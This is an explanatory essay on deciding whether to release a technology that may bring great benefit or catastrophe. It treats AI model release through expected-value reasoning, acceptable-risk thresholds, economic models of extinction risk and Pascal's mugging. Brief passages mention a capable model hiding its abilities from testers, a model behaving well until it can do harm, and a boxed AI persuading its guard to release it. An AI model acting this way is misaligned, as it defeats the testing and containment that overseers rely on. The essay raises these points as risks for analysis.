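# Whether to open the box: deciding to release a technology that may be a great benefit or a catastrophe

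## The box and what it stands for

A box case is a choice between leaving things as they are and taking an irreversible step that will probably help greatly but may cause a catastrophe. The name comes from the usual story, in which someone hands you a closed box. It probably holds a gift, perhaps a very large one, but there is a small chance that opening it sets off a disaster that nobody can undo. Philosophers, economists and writers on technology use stories like this to work out how a careful person should make this kind of choice.

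The question came up over the atomic bomb and later over biotechnology. In the 2020s it comes up mostly over artificial intelligence, because some of the people who build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) say the technology might end in disaster. The mathematician Häggström (2025) notes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed an open letter in May 2023 on the risk of human extinction from AI. Their companies have continued to release models since then.

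### The parts of a box case

Whether to open the box depends first on three quantities: the probability of catastrophe, p; the gain if all goes well, G; and the loss if it does not, L. Gain and loss are measured against the world in which the box stays shut. It is easy to forget that people in that world still die of diseases the contents might have cured, and still face every other danger.

Opening the box is a gamble because it cannot be undone. If the owner could close the lid again and put everything back, opening it would be a low-risk experiment. In most real cases, the people who decide whether to open it are also different from those who bear the result.

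The most common way to combine the quantities is to calculate the expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If leaving the box shut counts as zero, the expected value of opening it is (1 − p) × G − p × L. The formula does not account for consent, and it treats a one-off gamble with everything at stake the same way as a bet that could be repeated a thousand times. Much of the dispute over box cases is about whether those omissions are acceptable.

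### Where the image comes from

No one author clearly originated the box case. In the Greek myth, Pandora opens a jar and releases sickness, death and other evils, leaving only hope inside. The jar holds no gift to weigh against the evils, so it poses no real dilemma. Three months after Hiroshima, the chemist Thorfin Hogness, who had directed a division of the wartime Chicago laboratory that worked on the bomb, wrote that the weapon "has opened Pandora's box", in an essay that University of Chicago Magazine has republished. He was describing a box already opened, not a choice about whether to open one. Around 1948, Time's *Expiation*, a report on an article by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, put both benefits and dangers in the box. It described science as a "Pandora's chest" holding treasures as well as "imps of death", and presented Oppenheimer as unwilling to shut the lid even if scientists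 could.

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, the economist Weitzman (1979) models a searcher he calls Pandora, who faces closed boxes with unknown rewards. She pays a fee to open each box, and when she stops she keeps the best reward she has found, or a fallback reward if that is better. The boxes can stand for technologies under research, and the fallback for the existing technology. Weitzman gives each box a "reservation price", the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once she has a reward above the reservation price of every unopened box.

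In this model, Pandora can always fall back on the reward she already has, so the low end of a box's possible rewards has no effect on its reservation price, and a risky box with a rare large prize is worth opening early. But Weitzman allows in a footnote that investigating a box may cause a "catastrophic accident" that wipes out all rewards and ends the search. Suppose a box has no fee and holds a certain prize R, but opening it causes such an accident with probability q. Under his equation, Pandora should open it only if (1 − q) × R is larger than the reward she already has, because an accident would destroy that reward too.

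Joy (2000), a software designer writing in *Wired*, extended the image to intelligent machines. He wrote that the "new Pandora's boxes" of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were almost open, and that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining and can be copied freely once they are out. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that humanity should give up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

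The psychologist Steven Pinker treats the long history of the Pandora image as a reason to doubt new warnings of catastrophe. He puts Pandora first in a series of scare stories that includes Frankenstein, the population bomb and the Y2K bug. A record of false alarms is a fair reason to start by giving the next predicted catastrophe a low probability. But that record is weaker evidence than it looks when the prediction is extinction, because no civilisation could survive to record an extinction warning that came true.

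### What the variants change

Häggström begins with a hypothetical taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest family members when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver, annoyed at the delay, offers to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost anybody would refuse, and the arithmetic supports that choice. A passenger with forty years left to live would lose about five months on average by accepting a 1% chance of death, far more than the five minutes saved.

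He then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. Häggström sees three differences: nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, its stakes are vastly larger, and the taxi driver at least asks his passengers. He argues that all three oblige Altman to show more restraint than the driver. His argument about the size of the stakes is not secure. If the taxi carried eight billion people instead of four, the bargain would offer five minutes to everyone alive, and a widely useful technology might easily offer more. The decision depends on the ratio of gain to loss, and larger stakes can move that ratio either way. Häggström's case is stronger on consent and on the missing probability.

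Another version of the box, set on a television game show, adds a middle outcome. The stage holds 100 identical briefcases. Sixty-five are empty, thirty hold a ticket worth $1 billion to the contestant and to each member of the audience, and five hold gas that will kill the whole audience. Most of the audience do not understand the game, and a few people are already scrambling to open a briefcase. The gamble is worth an average of $300 million to each person before subtracting the 5% chance of death, so it breaks even for somebody who values his own life at $6 billion. Few people would accept the game because of that calculation, partly because the last half-billion does a person much less good than the first. The value in "expected value" must therefore mean how good an outcome is for people, and money is a poor measure of that at either extreme.

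Another version is a referendum. Experts know how to build artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and are sure it has a 90% chance of creating a utopia without disease or want and a 10% chance of killing everyone. They will build it only if a majority votes yes. The answer is much less obvious than in the taxi case because the gain is as large as anyone can imagine. A reader commenting on *The costs of caution* made the same point with an aeroplane that has a 10% chance of crashing. Almost nobody would board it to reach an ordinary country, but the answers would be mixed if it flew to a world without scarcity, conflict or disease. The commenter's main worry was that with AI, everyone has to board.

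A vote only partly meets that worry. Häggström reports a dilemma from Sven Ove Hansson, who has written on informed consent outside medicine. If every affected person may refuse, no project that affects many people can go ahead. If a majority can overrule the rest, the minority cannot opt out, so they have not given informed consent. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book against building superintelligence, objects that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want their families put at risk for a possible cure, and that medicine has other routes to the same benefits. The second objection, if it holds, shrinks G, because G counts only benefits that we could not get otherwise. The first also applies to keeping the box closed, since nobody has asked the sick whether they agree to wait.

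Some writers reject the choice between paradise and doom. *(M)ending the World*, an essay in the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes a magic button with a tiny, unspecified chance of solving all the world's problems and an equally tiny chance of killing everyone. If both chances are tiny, neither outcome will probably happen, and the essay criticizes public debate for ignoring the futures in between. This is a sound warning about framing, but it does not settle whether to release a technology, because the essay assumes that both chances are tiny, and people who estimate the risk from AI at 10% or more do not share that assumption.

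In Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the single box gives way to a giant urn. → 

Philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot return a ball to the urn because, as he writes, "we cannot un-invent."

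The urn differs from a box in two ways. People draw from it repeatedly, so a small chance per draw can add up, and the danger depends on the state of the world as well as on the ball. Bostrom imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs only glass, a metal object and a battery. Such a bomb would be ruinous because some people would use it and no state could stop them all. He hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation acquires far stronger policing and global governance. On this view, p depends partly on how people police and govern themselves, which they can change.

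The box case is separate from the AI-box experiment of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In that experiment, as LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* describes it, one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk a human guard into letting it out.

### Catastrophe, tails and uncertainty

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Bostrom mostly uses a lower threshold, "civilizational devastation", which covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. An estimate of the probability of one can't be used for the other, and people who estimate the probability of "catastrophe" from AI often don't say which they mean.

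Tail risk, named for the thin ends of a probability curve, is the chance of an outcome far worse than the typical one. In the game show, the typical outcome is an empty briefcase and the tail outcome is the gas. Someone who watched ten games, each with a fresh set of briefcases, would have about a 60% chance of seeing no gas. A run of harmless results is therefore weak evidence that a far worse outcome is impossible.

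The taxi, game show and referendum stories give the odds, and decision theorists call a choice with known odds a choice under risk. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can defend a single probability, and perhaps nobody can list all the outcomes. The magic button comes close to deep uncertainty. The writer David Chapman's black box is a purer example because its finder knows nothing about it.

The closest historical case to the box falls somewhere between the two. Häggström recounts that before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found ignition very unlikely, but in their report they still described further work as "highly desirable". Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so the p of 1945 reflected the limits of what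 was known then rather than a real hazard. The people in charge had no way to know that when they went ahead with the test.

Opinions on the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages and cites a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave 10 to 25 percent. Others think the risk is negligible. Even if people agreed on a number, they could still disagree about how much risk is worth taking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this personal threshold the Faust parameter.

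### How developers release a model

Release means making an AI model available beyond the team that built it. A model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. The forms of release differ mainly in who has the file.

The narrowest form is internal use, in which a company's own staff work with the model. This already opens the box partway. Häggström points out that staff need access to a model to test it, so a model that is dangerously good at manipulation would be in contact with people it could manipulate before anyone had measured that ability. The next form is access for selected partners, such as outside testers or a few trusted customers. Hosted access is wider still, and lets paying users or the general public send requests to a model that runs on the developer's computers. The developer keeps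 the weights, can watch for misuse, and can restrict or withdraw the service, but withdrawing it does not take back what users have already learned or built with the model.

With open weights, the developer publishes the model file itself, so anyone can copy the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and no one can recall the copies. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, an older essay, illustrates the danger with two invented researchers. Dr. Good publishes her designs but waits to run them until she has done the safety work, and Dr. Amoral downloads them and runs them right away. Under full openness, the essay argues, the most careless person in the world determines how soon the technology is used. The advantages of publication are that independent researchers can study the model directly, small firms and poorer countries can use it without anyone's permission, and no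 single company controls access.

A developer can also move along this range gradually through a staged release, giving access to a few users first and to more as evidence of safety comes in.

### Where a model release is unlike a box

Unlike the owner of the box in the story, who can only open it or leave it alone, a developer can inspect a technology before releasing it. Doval (2018), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studies a version of Weitzman's problem in which the searcher may take a box without inspecting it. She saves the cost of inspection but may end up with contents worse than she expected. AI developers face a similar trade-off, since tests take time and money. Their tests are also less conclusive than a look inside a box. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter in use, and that a sufficiently capable model might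 hide its abilities from the testers. Even after release, users went on finding new capabilities in frontier models for many months.

A developer can also open the box partway by giving limited access to a model. This limits how much harm the model can do if it misbehaves or is misused, and it produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot. It protects well against harms that grow with the number of users and appear early, but poorly against a model that behaves well until it has the means to do harm. Developers can also change what is in the box by retraining the model or adding safeguards after a bad test result, whereas the gas in the briefcase cannot be changed.

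Finally, each AI model is one of many boxes. Weitzman assumed that the boxes' contents are independent and that his searcher opens them one at a time, and he listed learning across boxes and parallel search among the things his analysis left out. Both occur in AI. Models built by similar methods may share flaws, so a trouble-free release is some evidence about the next one, though all of them may have the same hidden fault. Several companies are also developing models at once, so if one holds its model back, a rival may still release something similar within months, with more or less care. The baseline for each decision, the state of the world if this box stays shut, therefore depends on what other developers do.

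## Expected value and the highest acceptable risk

### The break-even probability

Once somebody has put numbers on the outcomes, expected value gives the box case an exact cut-off. Let the present world, with the box shut, be worth V. A safe opening raises that to V + B, where B is the benefit, and a catastrophe leaves a world worth 0. (B is the gain G, and V is the loss L.) Opening the box then has an expected value of (1 − p) × (V + B), since the catastrophe adds nothing, and leaving it shut has a value of V. Opening is better when

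p < B / (V + B).

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. If V = 100 and B = 50, it is 50/150, or one third. At that risk, the owner has a two-in-three chance of a world worth 150, so opening the box has an expected value of 100, the same as the world he already has. The expected value is 120 at a risk of 20%, but only 90 at a risk of 40%.

The limit depends only on the ratio of B to V. The five minutes saved in the taxi are about one part in four million of the passenger's remaining life, so his highest acceptable risk is about one in four million, not 1%. Conversely, anyone who accepts a risk p must think that B is at least p / (1 − p) times V. For a 10% risk, that is about 11% of V, so the referendum on superintelligence passes if the utopia would be more than 11% better than the present world. That is a very small improvement to require of a world without disease or want.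 Someone who agrees that the utopia would be that much better and still votes no must either count more in V than the lives of people now alive or use a rule other than expected value.

### When the shut box is dangerous too

So far the shut box has been perfectly safe, which flatters the case for leaving it alone. Suppose instead that the world with the box shut has its own probability q of catastrophe, from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and that a safe opening removes this danger. The shut box is now worth only (1 − q) × V. Opening is better when (1 − p) × (V + B) is larger than that, which rearranges to

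p < (B + qV) / (V + B).

With V = 100, B = 50 and q = 10%, the limit rises from 33% to 40%. If the contents have no other use (B = 0), the limit is q, because the owner is choosing between two risks of catastrophe and should take the smaller. If q is 100%, opening the box is worthwhile as long as it leaves any chance of survival.

It is generous to assume that a safe opening removes all of q. If half of the 10% risk remains afterwards, the limit is about 37%. If the technology instead raises the other dangers to 15%, the limit falls to about 29%, which is lower than it would be if keeping the box shut carried no risk.

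The best-known reasoning of this kind comes from Scott Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?*, written in early 2023 while he was working on safety at OpenAI. It defines a person's Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as they have answers. Aaronson confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". If keeping the box shut is safe, someone with that limit values the answers at about 2% of the total value of the present world.

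Many readers mistook the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the risk from AI. He gave that estimate separately in a second post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he also put at about 2% the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction. He then added the argument that the term qV expresses. Even before AI, he thought, the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century was far above 2%, and AI was about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it, or perhaps more likely. He favoured continuing AI research "with extreme caution".

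If AI removed all of that background danger, the formula would allow a risk far higher than 2%, even with B at zero. Aaronson makes a more modest comparison, in which AI causes a catastrophe in about one case in fifty and averts one about as often, so the two roughly cancel and the decision depends on the ordinary benefits. His estimate for averted catastrophes is the weak point, as he gives no more evidence for it than for the other estimate. He also writes that the background probability has certainly not fallen with the rise of AI, given the volatility AI might bring, which weakens the case that opening the box makes the rest of the world safer.

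*On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people should accept no added risk of extinction, since anyone who accepts it once will be talked into accepting it again until extinction happens. It allows two exceptions. The first is that AI might lower the total risk of extinction, which is the case where p is smaller than q. The second is that the alternative might be worse than extinction, for instance a permanent worldwide tyranny. In the formula, V is then below zero, and opening the box is better at any p.

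A commenter under the essay disputes the size of q, arguing that disasters such as nuclear war could wreck civilisation for millennia, but that almost nothing except AI could kill everyone in the next few decades. On that view the first exception hardly ever applies, and there is time to make AI safe before anyone needs it to prevent extinction. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the catastrophe. Aaronson lists nuclear war, runaway climate change and the collapse of ecosystems as possible causes of an existential catastrophe, and he imagines survivors arguing afterwards about what part AI played. This broad definition makes his q large, and a fair comparison needs a p that covers the same outcomes.

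### How the value scale changes the answer

The one-third limit in the worked example depends on the numbers 100 and 150, and depends heavily on what they measure. A change of units that doubles every value keeps the ratio the same, but a change in the value of the catastrophe alters the limit. If survivors would rebuild a world worth 20, the limit rises to 50/130, or 38%. If the catastrophe is worse than nothing, with a value of −50, the limit falls to 25%.

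The larger problem is that people tend to read such numbers as money. Suppose that opening the box safely makes everyone 50% richer. If a person's life were worth exactly what they consume, the highest acceptable risk would be one third. Hardly anybody values life that way, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones has worked out how the acceptable risk changes for people who don't.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from the sums that American regulators use for a human life, about $10 million for a forty-year-old with forty years left. That makes a year of life worth around $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it. Jones then uses a standard formula for the value, or utility, of living a year with consumption c:

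u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ).

Being dead has a utility of 0. The constant ū makes living better than being dead, and Jones sets it so that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1 the formula becomes ū + log c, so each doubling of consumption adds the same utility. At γ = 2 it becomes ū − 1/c, and ū is 7 if today's consumption is set to 1.

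When γ = 2, a year of life for the average American today is worth 7 − 1 = 6. It would be worth 6.99 with a hundred times the consumption and 7 with infinite consumption, so the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum utility. If nothing would otherwise change, the break-even probability for infinite wealth is therefore 1/7, about 14%. When γ = 3, the maximum utility is 6.5 and the break-even probability is 1/13, just under 8%. Logarithmic utility has no maximum, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain death.

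The same curves give much smaller limits for the 50% rise in consumption: 6.3% with the logarithm, 5.3% at γ = 2 and 4.4% at γ = 3, all far below one third. For moderate gains like this, the limit is low mainly because life is worth several times what people consume, and the choice of γ hardly matters. But the limit depends almost entirely on γ when the gains are enormous, as the builders of AI promise they will be.

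### Growth against extinction in Jones's model

The model closest to the box case has a single decision. Without AI, consumption per person grows at 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year, which means a life expectancy of 100 years. Adopting the AI raises growth to 10%, or in a second version delivers infinite consumption at once (a "singularity"). But at the moment of adoption there is a probability δ that every human dies. Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive in each future year, giving later years somewhat less weight, and calls the totals U₀ without AI and U₁ with it. Adoption is better when δ is below

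δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁.

This is the break-even probability again, with U₀ in place of V and U₁ in place of V + B. Jones's cut-offs are as follows.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

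Moving from the top row to the middle row cuts the acceptable risk for fast growth from about one in three to about one in twenty. In the middle row, replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only two percentage points, because fast growth already takes people close to the ceiling. The 7.1% limit is half the one-seventh limit for a world that would otherwise not grow, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually have brought much of the same gain without the AI.

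Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than higher consumption does. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra consumption raises utility only up to a ceiling, whereas extra years of life add to the total directly. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units". With his discounting, a death rate of 1% gives each person the equivalent of 50 full-value years, and a death rate of 0.5% gives about 67. That is a third more life, with each year worth nearly the full 7, whereas infinite consumption adds less than a tenth to the total.

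This is the expected-value approach's strongest argument for opening the box, and it depends on the medical claim that AI would double life expectancy, which Jones himself calls a large change. He supports the claim by citing AI's early use in protein folding and drug discovery, and by supposing that a technology able to raise growth to 10% would surely reduce mortality too. If slower or narrower research could bring the same cures, B should include only the years gained by having them sooner, and the acceptable risk moves back towards the first column.

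Jones also has a simpler model of how long to keep a dangerous AI running. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending the world. The best policy is to run it until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption (10% divided by 1%), and then stop, because by then people have too much to lose. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction reaches one in three. At γ = 2, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the accumulated chance of extinction is 4%. At γ = 3, it is to stop after less than two and a half years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

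If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best policy in all three cases is never to switch the AI on. At 2%, use should stop once a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption, and it is already worth six times. Jones says he made up both risk figures. With logarithmic utility, going from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from forty years of use to none, and people's estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than that.

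The model also explains why people with the same beliefs about the risk might disagree about whether to take it. On the γ = 2 curve, a year of life for someone who consumes half the American average is worth only two and a half times that person's consumption. At a yearly risk of 2%, the average American would refuse to run the AI at all, but this person would do best to run it for over five years and accept about a 10% chance of extinction. Jones concludes that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people do. This is awkward for the people who decide on frontier models, who are mostly rich and, on this account, ought to be more cautious than the public. It is also awkward for a rich country that demands a halt, because it is deciding for poorer people who might have chosen the gamble.

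Jones finds it unappealing that with γ at 1 or below, any risk short of certain annihilation is worth taking for infinite consumption, and he notes that a large literature in economics uses values above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) firmly favors caution. In its April 2026 version, a planner with realistic risk aversion spends heavily to reduce the danger of extinction, and may prefer to do without transformative AI (AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task) if the danger cannot be brought to zero. Only utility without a ceiling overturns this result, so it depends on the same assumption as Jones's. However, economists infer γ from ordinary choices about saving and insurance, which provide little evidence of how people would value a life fifty times richer than any they have known. If such wealth bought new kinds of experience, the ceiling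 could be higher than the formula assumes, and so could the acceptable risk.

In his model, Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, and that accounting for this could lower the cut-offs for acceptable risk.

### Paying to reduce the risk

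The break-even rule takes p as fixed, but a developer or a government can often change it, so a risk below the limit can still be higher than it should be. Suppose that p is 10% in the example with V = 100 and B = 50. Opening the box passes the rule easily, with an expected value of 135. If a safety programme costing 5 units would cut the risk to 5%, opening the box after the programme would have an expected value of 95% of 145, or nearly 138.

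Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much spending to reduce the risk is justified. He first notes that the United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of its GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

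The best amount to spend depends on how much of the risk spending can remove. In Jones's baseline case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years, and no amount of spending can eliminate more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones varies the assumptions one at a time, the best spending level stays above 5% of GDP.

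Jones then runs ten million simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges, including a risk between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year, and about two thirds of the runs justify at least 1%. In a third of the runs, the best level is zero, mostly because the risk is low and the spending does little. Those cases are not far from the baseline. If the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if money were a fifth as effective, the best policy would be to spend nothing. Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research reduces the chance of extinction, so the range Jones assumes is a guess. The case for at least some spending is stronger than the case for any particular percentage, since it only requires the risk to be around 1% and the research to do some good.

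None of these results puts any weight on people who are not yet born.

### Counting future people

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and whether the calculation includes those lives can change the answer by many orders of magnitude. Häggström considers an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a lot for a single product. He then uses Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. Counting them, the same risk means an expected loss of ten billion lives.

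Expected deaths have to be weighed against benefits. A product that saved more than 8,000 lives by speeding up medical research would prevent more deaths than it was expected to cause, but Häggström declines to state how large the benefit would have to be to justify release. He is also wary of multiplying probabilities by losses, because decision theorists disagree about whether to treat tiny probabilities of vast losses this way.

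Counting future people in the break-even formula raises V, and the effect on the highest acceptable risk depends on whether it also raises B. If there are 10^16 future people, they outnumber the present population by about 1.25 million to one. The benefit might go only to people alive now, as it would if the same technology were going to arrive safely a few decades later anyway. V then grows from 100 to about 125 million while B stays at 50, and the highest acceptable risk drops from one third to about one in 2.5 million. If a safe opening instead makes every future life 50% better, and this could never happen otherwise, B grows in the same proportion as V and the highest acceptable risk is still one third.

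People who cite the size of the future as a reason for speed are relying on the second case. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) answer the claim that humanity loses access to another galaxy with each year that AI is delayed. They reply that extinction could lose the whole cosmos, so anyone who cares about stakes on that scale should accept the delay and reduce the risk first. This reply works if the choice is between developing AI now and developing it later. It is weaker against someone who thinks humanity will never reach those galaxies without AI, because then the galaxies belong in B.

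In Jones's model, giving more weight to later years can lower or raise the acceptable risk. The acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it falls to zero as the discounting disappears. If the AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the limit from about 30% to about 91%, because every later generation lives longer too and, with births held constant, more people are alive at any time. To check that population growth was not driving the result, Jones tries a world with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling the length of life there still justifies a 50% risk of extinction. In this model, concern for the distant future gives more weight to whichever benefits or losses last longest, so it is not in itself a reason for caution, though it is often treated as one.

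In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, examines whether speeding up science is worth the danger that new biology will let people engineer deadlier viruses. He finds that, leaving aside any collapse of civilisation, the gains in health and income outweigh the new dangers as long as those dangers add less than about 0.15% a year to mortality. His forecasts come from a tournament in which 170 people, half specialists and half generalists with a strong forecasting record, debated such risks at length. Their estimates are well below that threshold.

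Extinction makes the answer much less clear. The specialists' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction is 140 times the generalists'. In one version of the model, the specialists' estimate implies that faster science does more harm than good for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare. Under the generalists' estimate, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that for faster science to do more harm than good. A hundred years is a low value to place on the whole human future, so for most people who care about later generations, the answer depends in practice on which forecasters they trust.

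The risk from AI looks serious even without counting future people. Jones gets his high spending figures without them, and adding just one future generation the size of the present one raises his baseline from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Häggström sympathizes with the philosophy that gives weight to the far future, but now regards it as an impractical detour when people alive today are in danger.

### What the stated limits apply to

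People have put numbers on the highest acceptable risk since the first atomic bomb. Kent (2003) recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have called off the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million. Kent found no calculation behind the figure. In 2000, Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question at Los Alamos, suggested to Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up and that it was far too high an estimate of the danger.

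Kent was writing about a later scare, that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists had argued from astronomical evidence that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this safe. Kent pointed out that with about six billion people alive, a risk below that limit could still mean up to 120 expected deaths. He calculated that the risk should be no higher than about 10^-15 a year to match the standards regulators already apply to radiation, even if we place no value on future generations.

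Set beside the limits for AI, these figures differ by a factor of trillions, but they are not limits on the same thing.

| Source | Highest acceptable risk | What the limit covers | What the risk would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton, as Kent reports | 3 in a million | The first atomic bomb tests | A weapon in wartime |
| Kent | About 10^-15 a year | A physics experiment | Scientific knowledge |
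| Hendrycks and colleagues | 0.001% a century, as an example | Existential risk as AI develops | The benefits of AI, obtained slowly |
| Aaronson | 2% | One bargain for all of humanity | Answers to its greatest questions |
| Jones, with γ = 2 | 4.9%, or 29% with longer lives | A single decision to adopt advanced AI | Growth of 10% a year |

The period a risk limit covers matters as much as the number. A single gamble at Aaronson's 2% would use up the risk that Hendrycks and colleagues allow for 2,000 centuries. Aaronson's figure also covers only one exchange, in which humanity gets everything it wants to know, so it can't be used to judge a single product that delivers a small part of that. Häggström warns against treating a Faust parameter as the allowance for each new model, since the risks of successive releases add up. If 2% is the limit for all of AI development, the limit for any one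 release has to be much smaller and should depend on how much that release contributes.

The numbers also come from different kinds of reasoning. Jones's cut-offs are break-even points, at which the gamble is exactly as good as leaving things alone. The figure from Hendrycks and colleagues is a target for a careful developer who can reduce the risk by taking longer, so it should be well below break-even. Someone could consistently accept both, believing that a 4% risk would be worth taking if it could never be lowered, but reckless if more work would lower it.

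AI developers have mostly avoided putting a number on the risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the companies' published safety policies and gives one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance. That company's policy refers to "severe harm" without defining it and promises to bring risks to an "acceptable" level. Its thresholds describe the model capabilities that would trigger extra safeguards, which implies some tolerance for risk but doesn't show how much. The evaluation recommends that companies state the most risk they will accept in each area, preferably as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. It also notes that a company operates with some risk tolerance whether or not it writes one down.

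## Very small probabilities of very large losses

Expected value counts every probability, however small, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion deaths is as bad as one certain death. This hardly matters in ordinary life, where the losses people face are too small to make up for such long odds, but in a box case the loss may be everything. Häggström's hypothetical AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which is an expected loss of ten billion lives if future people are counted. If the chance were one in a trillion, the expected loss would still be ten thousand lives.

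Many people who are happy to use expected value for everyday gambles balk at using it here. The usual defence of the rule is that it does best on average over many bets, but a person would have to take a one-in-a-trillion gamble about a trillion times before the average became a useful guide. Nobody can measure such a small probability, either. If one in a quadrillion is as reasonable a guess as one in a trillion, the expected loss could just as reasonably be put at ten lives, and the decision depends on which guess is used. Philosophers use the word fanaticism for the view that a tiny probability of a large enough gain or loss outweighs any certain but moderate one.

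### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The mugger promises to come back the next day with double the money, and then with ten times as much. Pascal refuses, but admits that there may be a 1-in-1,000 chance that the man is honest, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal still refuses, because the wallet holds 10 livres and he doubts that the man has 20,000.

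The mugger then offers happy days of life instead of money. He has heard that Pascal maximises expected value and measures it in such days, with 2,000 exactly twice as good as 1,000. He claims to have magical powers that can grant any finite number of them. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly false, but he puts the chance that the man has the powers and will keep any promise, however large, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16). Losing the wallet would be as bad for Pascal as losing one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would be a fair bet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, so Pascal would give up the equivalent of one day for an expected 100. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

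Nothing in the story is infinite, unlike in the historical Pascal's wager, which holds that any chance of eternal bliss outweighs every earthly loss. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's original version, which the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* recounts, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. This version is closer to the decision about opening the box, because the victim pays a small, certain amount to avoid a tiny chance of a vast loss.

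One reply is that bigger promises are less believable. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Pascal reasons this way about the 20,000 livres and that the mugger does not object. If Pascal's confidence fell at least as fast as the promises grew, the mugger would gain nothing by raising the offer. On this view, Pascal's mistake is that he later gives a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion to any promise, however many days the mugger adds.

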